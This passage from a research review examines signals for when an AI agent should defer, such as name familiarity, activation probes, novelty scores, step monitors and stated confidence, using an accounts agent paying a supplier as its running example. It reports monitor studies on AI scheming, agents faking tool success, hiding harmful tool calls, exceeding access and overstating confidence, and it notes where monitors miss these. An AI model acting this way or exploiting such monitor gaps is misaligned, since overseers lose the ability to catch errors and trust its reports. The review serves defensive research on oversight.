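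Semantic entropy, calculated from the same five answers, seemed to have the opposite strengths. It was worse than the concentration measures at separating famous from invented athletes (0.71 to 0.83), but it predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. Brzezinka concludes that the two signals carry different information, which may be true. But the comparison isn't fair, because the semantic entropy figures cover all 126 athletes, while the concentration measures were tested on separating right from wrong answers among the famous ones only. In the largest model, 84 of the 107 athletes counted as wrong were presumably obscure or invented, so much of semantic entropy's score could have come from detecting unfamiliar names. The larger models also gave more consistent answers about famous athletes, sometimes repeating the same invented detail, which semantic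 entropy would miss.

The Bielik models almost never declined to answer. Two thirds of the 2,520 answers were about obscure or invented athletes, yet an audit by another language model found only two refusals and one hedged answer. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it can't be the whole explanation. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma 4 12B refused all five times for 28 of the obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. Bielik's training is a more likely cause. An external gate on unfamiliar names would help a model like this a great deal, because its own refusals provide almost no protection.

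Gemma also had a weaker familiarity signal for the athletes and musicians, many of whom are famous mainly in Poland. A list of famous names is therefore a poor substitute for testing a particular model's knowledge.

### Looking for a signal about the fact

To predict whether the model knows a particular fact, the gate has to read the activations at a token after the question, where they reflect both the name and what the user wants to know about it.

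Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal in the chat version of Gemma 2B, a predecessor of Gemma 2 2B. They set aside the questions that the model refused and read the SAE latents at the end of the prompt, in the marker that opens the model's turn. For each latent they compared the activations before right and wrong answers:

t = (mean before right answers − mean before wrong answers) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

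Here s₁ and n₁ are the standard deviation and number of cases for right answers, and s₀ and n₀ are the same for wrong ones. A value far from zero means the two averages differ by more than chance would easily produce. As with the name latents, the researchers chose the latent whose weakest result across the types of name was strongest.

In ordinary text, this latent is active on statements about missing information, for example that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". It predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. With a tuned threshold, it had an F1 score of 72, which combines the share of wrong answers it flags with the share of its flags that are correct. That is only a modest improvement if half the answers were wrong, since flagging every answer would then score 67.

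The test left out basketball players because the model refused nearly all questions about them. The remaining questions covered both known and unknown names, so some of the latent's AUROC may come from unfamiliar subjects. The latent may well have missed a case like Karpathy's.

In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) trained linear probes at the end of the prompt to predict whether a model would recall a particular fact, such as a film's director. Gemma 2 2B could recall some facts and not others for 1,865 of their 3,669 names, so a single label for each of those names would have been wrong about some of the facts. On held-out facts, the probes' AUROC was about 0.90 for both sizes of Gemma 2 and about 0.85 for three models from the older, open Pythia family (1.4 to 12 billion weights).

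The study's labels made this task easier than predicting whether an answer would be right. A fact counted as known if the correct tokens mostly ranked among the model's 500 most likely, and as forgotten if they mostly ranked in the least likely 30% of its vocabulary. The study excluded facts in between. A model that ranks the right director's name 300th will write a different name, even though the fact counts as known. The probe may therefore be detecting whether a fact left any trace in the model.

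Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used the answers themselves. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and marked the answer right or wrong. They then averaged the vectors for right answers (μ₁) and for wrong answers (μ₀). For a new question with vector h, the score is:

score = (h − m) · w / |w|, where w = μ₁ − μ₀ and m = (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2

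The score is positive when h lies closer to the average for right answers. The researchers calculated w from trivia questions, then tested it on other kinds of question in six models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

| Test questions | AUROC across the six models |
| --- | --- |
| Other trivia | 0.73–0.83 |
| A person's year of birth | 0.68–0.83 |
| The country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| Olympic gold medallists | 0.59–0.77 |
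| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.50–0.60 |

To check whether the probe had simply learned which questions look hard, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier on the text of the questions alone. This classifier did slightly better than the probe on trivia in five of the six models but usually worse on the other factual subjects, so the model's activations do seem to contain information about what that particular model knows. The probe needed only 160 labeled questions for a robust result. It failed on the mathematics problems, which take several steps, and an agent working out a payment from an invoice is doing something closer to those than to trivia.

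The researchers suggest that the score measures the model's confidence. When a model answered "I don't know", the question usually had one of the lowest scores. But Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's year of birth as 1892 instead of 1882, and that was one of its highest-scoring wrong answers. A model that deferred whenever the score was low would still have given that answer, and it might have withheld some correct but low-scoring answers about less famous actors.

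### Mistakes that resemble recall

Mistakes about someone as famous as Milne may be hard to detect because the model produces them in much the same way as correct answers. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with Chicago instead of Honolulu because the names Barack Obama and Chicago often appear together in text. The model is still using what it has learned about Obama, whereas for an unknown person it could only guess a city.

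Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated these two kinds of error in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They blocked attention from the subject's name to the last token of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error, meaning that it depended heavily on the name, if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. They called the other wrong answers unassociated errors. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

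The researchers then trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers.

| Where the probe reads | Llama, associated errors | Llama, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

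All the probes detected unassociated errors well and associated ones poorly. Some of this follows from the definitions, most directly for the attention probe, since an associated error has to depend on the name about as much as a correct answer does. But associated errors also resembled correct answers in ways the definition doesn't guarantee. For example, corrupting the activations at the name or at the last token had a similar effect on both.

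The overall score of a detector trained on a mixture of errors can hide this weakness. Llama's probes reached about 0.8 on such a mixture, mostly by detecting the unassociated errors. Developers therefore need to break down an AUROC like Ferrando and colleagues' 0.732 by type of error before relying on the detector to catch confident mistakes.

Training the model to refuse had the same problem. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. When they trained it on questions that had led to associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. Training on unassociated errors also made Llama refuse 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

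### Does popularity make mistakes more confident?

If associated errors depend on what a model has learned about a subject, they should be more common for popular subjects. Cheang and colleagues sorted subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. For the least popular group, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. The total error rate was therefore lower for the most popular group (48%, compared with 95%), but the share of errors that were associated was higher (29%, compared with about 1%).

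In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) looked instead at how popular the wrong answers were. They tested six models on who directed a film and who performed a song, and three of the models on where a basketball player was born. They measured an answer's popularity by counting the languages in which Wikipedia has a page on it. Depending on the topic, about 40 to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the right ones. Another common mistake was to choose something that Wikipedia often mentions together with the subject of the question, such as a film's producer instead of its director.

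The models also tended to be more confident in such mistakes. Among wrong answers about films and songs, the probability a model assigned to its answer rose with the number of Wikipedia articles mentioning both the answer and the subject. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66 after the researchers controlled for the other popularity measures. For basketball players' birthplaces, the correlation was close to zero.

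The evidence that models prefer answers because they are popular is weaker. For films, ChatGPT's wrong answers were typically less popular than the right ones, with a median of 5 languages against 21. Ni and colleagues also describe their results as correlations, not proof that popularity causes overconfidence.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, provide evidence against fame as the cause. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that roughly fit two similar scientists, each with one added fact that ruled out one of the two, and asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 to choose between the names. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61% of the questions. Every model was wrong less often on those questions, the opposite of what we would expect if fame misled them. With low reasoning effort, Claude was wrong 17% of the time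 when the wrong scientist was more famous and 34% of the time otherwise.

Hu and colleagues think the models were misled by associations between a scientist and a particular award, institution or field. This fits Ni and colleagues' finding that a model's confidence depends on how often the answer and the subject appear together in the training text. Developers can count these co-occurrences, and when Ni and colleagues combined the count with the model's confidence, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.84 to 0.88. However, associations can't explain every confident mistake, and only the company behind a commercial model can count co-occurrences in its training text.

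Many of the scientist mistakes were not due to missing knowledge either. Hu and colleagues asked separately about the deciding fact for each scientist. Claude, at low effort, answered both questions correctly in 76% of cases but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. Even a perfect test of whether the model knows the relevant facts would have missed these mistakes.

### What a familiarity gate would miss

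Newer models recognise more names, so a familiarity gate flags fewer of them. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised 93% of a set of public figures and Gemini 3.8 Flash 99%. For the people they recognised, both models were almost always right about age but gave the correct country of residence only about 87% of the time. A gate that let the models answer whenever they recognised a name would therefore have allowed a wrong country for about one recognised person in eight.

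The same experiment gives less reason to expect that a slightly altered name will look unfamiliar. Claude mistook 66% of near-miss names for the famous person they resembled, and Gemini mistook 95%. Correcting a misspelled name is usually helpful, but not when the apparent misspelling is the actual name of a fraudster's company. These figures measure the models' answers, and their activations might still have reflected the difference, as Gemma 2 2B's did for "Michael Joordan".

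A model can also choose the wrong action when nothing in the situation is unfamiliar. One of Hu and colleagues' 500 everyday scenarios involves a toll receipt that the payroll office only needs to scan, while the toll agency requires the original for a refund. When asked what to give payroll, one model chose the original, although a copy would have been enough. The four models got between 3.6% and 36.4% of the 500 scenarios wrong.

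Signals other than familiarity did not do much better on the scientist questions. Hu and colleagues tried several existing detectors on Llama 3.1 8B's answers. Those based on activations had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66, and those based on uncertainty, including semantic entropy, had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.58. A checker that compared the answer with full profiles of both scientists reached 0.987. When the four larger models received the profiles before answering, their mistakes almost disappeared. For the accounts agent, the equivalent is checking the account number against the supplier ledger, which the software would have to do even when the name is familiar.

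## Do models register unfamiliar situations as well as unfamiliar names?

Most of the suppliers, customers and files an agent handles at work have names that, like Brennick Castings, never appeared in its training text. Suppose the firm has 400 suppliers and the model recognises 30 of them. A gate that detected unknown names perfectly would hold back every payment to the other 370, though almost all of those payments would be legitimate. The gate needs to detect unfamiliar situations instead, such as a supplier changing its bank details the day before a large payment.

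### Names that the context explains

An agent often reads something about a private name before it acts. The ledger might describe Brennick Castings as a foundry in Leeds that the firm has paid every month since 2016. That description might switch off the unknown-name signal, but no published experiment seems to have tested this. The prompts in the experiments on Gemma, Llama and Claude 3.5 Haiku included little or no description of the names.

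A description that comes after a name can't change the activations at that name. But the agent writes the supplier's name again in the payment call, after it has read the ledger, and the activations there could contain information from the ledger entry. An experimenter could measure the known-name latent at "Castings" in the payment call, with and without the ledger entry, and compare the results with those for a famous company's name.

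The closest evidence comes from *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025), which tests whether a complete name can be recovered from the activations at its last token. Without context, exact recovery succeeded for up to 65% of names in some models, and frequent names were easier to recover. Context improved recovery. The surrounding text therefore changes what the activations at a name contain, though recovering a name is different from recognising whose it is.

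Either result would be a problem for a gate. If the signal stays on after the description, the gate stops nearly every payment. If the description switches the signal off, a fraudster can switch it off too by adding a few lines about the fake supplier to the invoice email. The signal would then be safe to use only if it also depended on where the description came from.

### Measuring distance from ordinary cases

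A novelty score doesn't depend on sorting names into known and unknown. To calculate one, a developer needs a reference set, such as the activations from three thousand past payments, and a measure of distance. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new activation, μ is the average of the reference activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Because the formula uses the inverse of Σ, a deviation counts for more in directions where ordinary cases hardly vary.

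Suppose an activation has only two numbers, a and b. Across ordinary payments each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The formula becomes:

D² = (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36

For a payment at (2, 2), D² is 1.6 / 0.36, or about 4.4, so D is about 2.1. For a payment at (2, −2), D² is 14.4 / 0.36, or 40, so D is about 6.3. Both points are about 2.8 from the average in a straight line, but the second has a larger D because two numbers that normally rise together are on opposite sides of their averages. This helps detect unfamiliar situations, because a large payment and a change of bank details may each be routine while the combination is rare.

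Real activations have thousands of numbers. With 4,096, Σ has more than eight million separate entries, and three thousand payments are too few even to make it invertible, so researchers simplify the calculation. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the changes in activations from each layer to the next. Within a layer, it divides each number by its standard deviation and ignores the correlations. In the two-number example, both payments would then score 2.8.

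Some methods don't use distance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions, which estimate how much the model's outputs on two inputs depend on the same weights. It still starts from a trusted set of examples on which the model behaves normally.

### Detecting when a model changes its method

Several tests of novelty scores have used "quirky" models, which researchers train to make mistakes in certain contexts. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, the model learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts if its first digit was one too high.

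The researchers trained a probe at every layer to judge whether an answer was true, using only Alice's easy questions. They joined the probes' outputs into one vector per question and fitted the mean μ and covariance Σ to those vectors. They checked whether the Mahalanobis distance was greater for Bob's hard questions than for Alice's. The AUROC averaged 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. It was lower, between 0.69 and 0.90, for questions about capitals, science and authors, where the models had learned much less of a difference between Alice and Bob.

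Some of this success may have come from the new name rather than the new situation. The reference set contained only Alice's prompts, so the name "Bob" alone could have raised the distance. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, and tested the detectors on names that were not in the reference set. Detection got worse, or at least no better, on every task except modular addition.

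With more names, the results varied greatly between tasks and between the two base models. The table gives the average AUROC for some tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squaring a number | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Whether a city has over 30,000 people | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Whether a review is positive | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned to answer the population questions differently for Bob, but even its best detector scored only 0.58 on them. The task was also flawed because the right answer was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and none of her hard ones, so her hard questions may have looked new as well.

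The formula mattered less than what the detectors measured. Johnston and colleagues also tried the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the space is around a new case and around its neighbours. Across tasks and layers, its AUROCs correlated at 0.97 with those of the Mahalanobis distance. Other detectors used attribution, an estimate of how much each attention head affects the answer. Their AUROCs correlated at only 0.60 with those of the activation-based detectors, and they sometimes did modestly better than chance where those detectors did not. On average, however, they did no better than the activation-based detectors, and simply combining the two kinds of measurement did not help.

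Two details limit what we can conclude about unfamiliarity from these experiments. The detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer as on questions where they would differ (0.83 and 0.79 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral). They were therefore detecting how the model reached its answer, and a gate built on them would hold back many correct actions. The models had also been trained on Bob's prompts, which were new only to the detectors. Such detectors might catch an accounts agent that had learned a careless rule for some kinds of payment, provided the reference set contained only payments it had handled carefully.

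### Treating unusual text as dangerous

Some researchers have proposed novelty as a general test of safety, because new kinds of attack keep appearing and nobody can collect examples of them in advance. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a detector from about 40,000 harmless prompts and no harmful ones. They converted each text into vectors with three separate embedding models, so the score measures how unusual the text is and doesn't use the monitored model's activations.

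In a preliminary test on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for straight-line distance, so accounting for correlations can help a great deal. The complete method measures where each new text lies relative to its nearest neighbours in the reference set, and flags texts whose position would be unusual for a safe text.

At a threshold that catches 95% of the offensive posts in the OffensEval collection, the two versions of the method flag only 2.0% and 2.5% of safe prompts. To catch 95% of the harmful requests in two harder collections, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, they have to flag 45% to 67% of safe prompts. The OffensEval result may also overstate how well the method works. OffensEval consists of tweets, while the safe prompts are mostly instructions for an assistant, so the method could partly be detecting a difference in style.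 A forged invoice is more like the requests in the harder collections, because the forger tries to make it look like any other invoice.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, used the model's own activations. They rewrote the activations for safe inputs with an SAE and sorted them into clusters of similar inputs. For a new input with SAE strengths z, the simpler of their two methods finds the nearest cluster centre c and computes:

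score = Σ |zⱼ − cⱼ|, summed over the features most often active on safe inputs

The idea is that similar inputs activate much the same small set of features, so the detector can ignore the rest and needs far less data. But the sum then leaves out any feature that is almost never active on safe inputs, even one that represents the danger the gate is meant to catch. The method can detect that danger only through its effects on common features.

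Novelty detection still worked fairly well. Across six models with 1.5 to 26 billion weights, the two methods had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.94, and the plain Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.91. A linear probe that was also trained on unsafe examples reached 0.97 to 0.99. A probe is the better choice when a developer can collect examples of the danger. Novelty scores are meant for dangers that nobody has examples of, but without examples, their accuracy is hard to estimate.

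### Remembering when something was learned

Another way to detect novelty might be to look for traces of the model's training history. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six datasets, one after another, each with facts about different historical figures. They replaced every real name with an invented alias so that the model could not draw on what it already knew. They averaged the activations for questions about the aliases from each dataset. The order of the six averages along a single direction matched the order in which the model had learned the datasets.

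A linear probe distinguished aliases in the first dataset from those in the last with about 90% accuracy. The researchers tested the probe on aliases left out of its training, but the model had learned facts about all of them. The 90% therefore measures how well the activations separate old from recent learning, and doesn't directly measure how they respond to things absent from the model's training.

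In copies of the model saved after each stage, aliases that the model had yet to learn lay at one end of the direction, followed by those learned long ago, with the most recent ones at the other end. A direction that separated learned from unlearned aliases also ordered the six datasets. The known-name signal Ferrando and colleagues found may therefore be one part of a finer scale, although Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that both could reflect some form of confidence. When they matched the old and recent aliases on various measures of activation size and output confidence, the probe still worked at most token positions.

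A graded signal is harder to use for deciding when to defer than a clean split between familiar and unfamiliar. From the fourth stage on, aliases from the first dataset looked the same as unlearned ones along the original direction, though another direction still separated them. Training on one dataset for three times as long moved its average towards the recent end, so the position depends on how much the model trained on a dataset as well as when. When the model trained for 30 more rounds on all six datasets mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%. The experiments have not yet covered models trained from scratch, which usually see text in mixed order.

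One further experiment is more relevant to unfamiliar situations, which are usually new combinations of familiar things. The researchers put every alias in both of two training stages but used different questions in each. In one stage the model might learn when a figure was born, and in the other what he did. A probe was only about 60% accurate at identifying which stage had contained a particular question about an alias, and this signal vanished after mixed training. In this small model, at least, the activations held much more information about when the model had learned a name than about when it had seen a particular question about that name.

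### The misplaced coin

A novelty score can work only if the model's activations change with whatever makes the situation new. The clearest test comes from small agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they later moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end anyway. It had kept its skills but learned the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

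Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, asked whether such an agent could avoid the mistake by requesting help in unfamiliar situations. They trained one agent with the coin at the end of the level and another with the coin in random places. The first agent then played levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent's score crossed a threshold, the second acted as an expert and chose the move. A run earned 10 points if the agent reached the coin and none otherwise. The researchers ran each experiment on 1,000 random seeds, which generate different levels, and compared methods that requested help equally often.

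The first five scores came from the agent's own choice of move: the probability of its most likely move, the probability of the move it picked, the logits (raw network outputs) behind those two probabilities, and the entropy of all the probabilities. The thresholds came from ordinary training levels. If the agent asked for help whenever its top probability was in the lowest 20% of training values, it would ask on about 20% of moves in those levels.

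The agent did better with each of the five scores than when it played alone, and no score was significantly better than the others. But it made most of its requests for help at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked for help when it reached the coin, even though the coin's position was the only thing that had changed since training. A payment agent that behaved this way would usually ask for help after it had sent the money.

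The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, a novelty score that doesn't depend on the choice of move. It trains a network to map ordinary observations close to a single point, then measures how far from that point a new observation lands. One version used the image on the screen, and the other used activations from the agent's second-to-last layer. Both did better than the five earlier scores, though the image version only barely did.

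However, an agent that requested help at random, with equal probability at every step, did about as well as both versions of Deep SVDD and significantly better than the five scores based on moves. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because many come early, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin. The activation version of Deep SVDD also spread its requests over the whole level, and the researchers found no correlation between those requests and the coin appearing. A score can therefore improve results without detecting unfamiliar situations. A developer would have to compare a payment gate with one that stops the same share of payments at random to rule this out.

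To find out how much better the agent could do, the researchers trained two controllers directly on the levels with random coins. Each controller decided at every step whether the agent or the expert should move. Both did far better than every other method, but this approach would be impossible in practice because nobody can train on situations they haven't foreseen.

| What the controller could see | Requests when the coin was visible | Requests when it was not |
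| --- | --- | --- |
| The image on the screen | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| The agent's activations | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The controller that received the image requested help when the coin appeared. The controller that received only activations tended to request help near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin. Running to the right had always been enough during training, so the agent did not need to represent the coin.

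This evidence is strong but indirect. A controller may not use all the information available to it, especially when a rule about ledges works so well, and an earlier layer might still have represented the coin. Training a probe to predict the coin's position from each layer would test this more directly.

If the explanation is right, a better formula would not have helped. Suppose the agent computes the same activation h for an ordinary situation s and a dangerous one s′. Any score f that depends only on the activation must then give both the same value:

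if h(s) = h(s′), then f(h(s)) = f(h(s′))

A novelty score can't flag what the model doesn't encode, and encoding isn't always enough. The image on the screen contained the coin, but the image-based score hardly helped. Trinh and colleagues suggest this is because the coin takes up far fewer pixels than the background, the ground and the monsters.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. No method came first in more than three of them, and random requests were again hard to beat. Controllers that could see the raw observations did better than those that saw only the agent's internal state in 15 of the 19. Scores based on the agent's confidence significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

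None of these environments involves a language model, and there is good reason to expect language models to encode more. CoinRun rewarded one thing, whereas a model that predicts all kinds of text benefits from representing almost anything that text describes. A language model probably encodes a changed account number better than the game agent seems to have encoded the coin, but the change may have just as small an effect on the score.

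### Later tests with tools and language agents

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested novelty scores on conversations in which an assistant misbehaves, some of them involving tool calls. They trained a guard model, a classifier that judges whether a conversation is safe, on data that deliberately left out seven kinds of failure. They then combined its output with the Mahalanobis distance of its final-layer activations from those for safe training conversations:

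combined score = guard score + λ × distance

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of the kinds of failure already in the training data. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations caused a false alarm, using the distance raised average detection across the seven new kinds of failure from 38.8% to 44.8% for a guard model with 9 billion weights. The gains were uneven, as these five kinds show.

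| New kind of failure | Guard alone | Guard plus distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts that get around the model's refusals | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Long-term scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Pretending that a failed or non-existent tool worked | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding harmful tool calls from the user | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The two kinds of failure that involve tools most resemble the accounts agent's case, and the combined score missed more than 90% of both. Many of the new conversations had activations similar to those of the training conversations. Feng and colleagues think that a model's representations can fail to distinguish cases whose differences did not matter in training, much as the game agent seems to have done with the coin. They also tried perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is on average. It did poorly on tool calls because a few strange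 tokens hardly change the average of a long conversation.

The same study measured false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar input. When the researchers translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none, but the guard combined with the distance measure flagged 98.4%. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set, the false alarm rate fell to 7.6%, and average detection of real failures stayed at 44.8%.

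This is encouraging for private names. A firm could put ordinary payments to obscure suppliers in the reference set, so that a supplier no longer looks unusual just for being obscure. But the Swahili conversations were all new in the same way, while suppliers, file types and customers' requests differ in many ways, so 20 examples might help much less. Any unnoticed fraudulent payments in the reference set would also count as normal.

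Feng and colleagues scored conversations that were already complete, when a harmful tool call would already have run. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, monitored agents step by step. This monitor uses no activations. It measures what can be seen from outside, such as the text of each step, the tools called and the time taken. From healthy runs alone, it learns to predict the next step, and it adds up its prediction errors as the run continues:

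Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is how surprising step t is, and κ is a small allowance for ordinary variation. If κ is 0.5 and three steps in a row each have a surprise of 1, S rises to 0.5, then 1, then 1.5. Several slightly odd steps can therefore cause an alarm even if none of them would alone. The monitor is better suited to an agent that slowly drifts from its task than to one about to make a single bad transfer. In a collection of failed runs from another research group, 61% ended within three steps of the first mistake, and the monitor caught none of those at the chosen alarm level.

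Normal behavior also differed between models. A monitor fitted to runs by Qwen 2.5 7B did little better than chance on Llama 3.1 8B doing the same tasks, with an AUROC of 0.527 and false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After Dubey refitted it to Llama's runs, the AUROC was 0.885. A firm that upgraded the model behind its accounts agent would probably have to collect a new reference set.

Dubey deliberately caused most of the failures in these tests. On natural failures, the monitor's AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.42, so the failed runs usually looked more normal than the successful ones. There were few natural failures, but the result is plausible because an invented figure in a report need not change anything else about the run. On another group's collection of unsafe runs, the monitor caught 51% of those in which the agent used more access than it should have, but only 4% of those in which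 it gave inaccurate information.

Dubey also wrote a simple program that recalculates an agent's stated total from the agent's tool results. On the same runs, the program caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with a false alarm rate of 17%.

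## What does reading activations add to asking the model or sampling its answers?

Before the accounts agent pays Brennick Castings, its software could estimate the risk of a mistake without using the model's activations. It could ask the model how confident it is, look at the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, or have the model repeat the step ten times and measure the semantic entropy of the results. These methods differ from a probe in how much access to the model they need, how much compute they use and when the score is ready.

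| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | When the score is ready |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | Any model that answers questions | A few more tokens | After the model replies |
| Token probabilities | A provider that returns them, or the weights | Almost none | As the model writes |
| Semantic entropy | Any model that can be run repeatedly | About ten more answers, plus grouping them by meaning | After all the samples |
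| Probe on activations | The weights and labeled examples | Almost none per token | Before or while the model writes |

Many commercial providers restrict access to token probabilities. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek return them through one of their interfaces, but only for the tokens the model chose. Entropy calculated from these probabilities is therefore likely to be slightly too low.

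### Stated confidence in current models

Asking is the easiest option, and the best recent models answer fairly well. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They scored the probabilities with the Brier score:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability, and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states 90% adds 0.01 to the sum when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. A model that guesses at random among four options and states 25% each time would score 0.1875 on average.

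Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). But five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but scored 0.121 at the highest.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six flagship models on a task closer to the accounts agent's job. Each model used tools to search folders of synthetic financial documents, answered 41 questions three times each, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. When the folders also contained irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of 90 or more for 118 of its 123 answers, so a gate that deferred every answer below 90 would have deferred five.

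| Model | Wrong answers deferred | Right answers deferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 4 of 26 | 1 of 97 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14 of 23 | 23 of 95 |

The second row leaves out four wrong answers for which Fable 5 gave no confidence number. The counts are approximate because the automatic grader rejected some right answers written in an unexpected form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Across all six models, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more, but a provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

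An overconfident score can still be useful for a gate. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate for the 87 valid problems was 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). Constant estimates of 50% would have had a better Brier score. Yet the model's estimates had an AUROC of 0.714. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70.

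A developer can correct for inflated numbers by raising the threshold. That doesn't help when right and wrong answers get nearly the same number, as happened with GPT-5.6-sol's answers about the documents.

### What stated confidence depends on

The wording of the question can greatly change a model's confidence. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) measured the confidence of five small Qwen2.5 models in three ways. They asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels such as "fairly confident", and for a choice between answering and passing. In the third method, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0. The rank correlations between the three measures ranged from −0.07 to 0.25.

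Under that scoring, a model that is right with probability p scores p − 2(1 − p) points on average by answering, so it should answer whenever p is above two thirds. The models stated a confidence of at least 90 in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but declined to answer in 27% of those. Each time they declined, the stated confidence, the decision to decline, or both must have misrepresented how likely the model was to be right.

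These are small models from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that judgements fit stated confidence better in recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models than in their predecessors.

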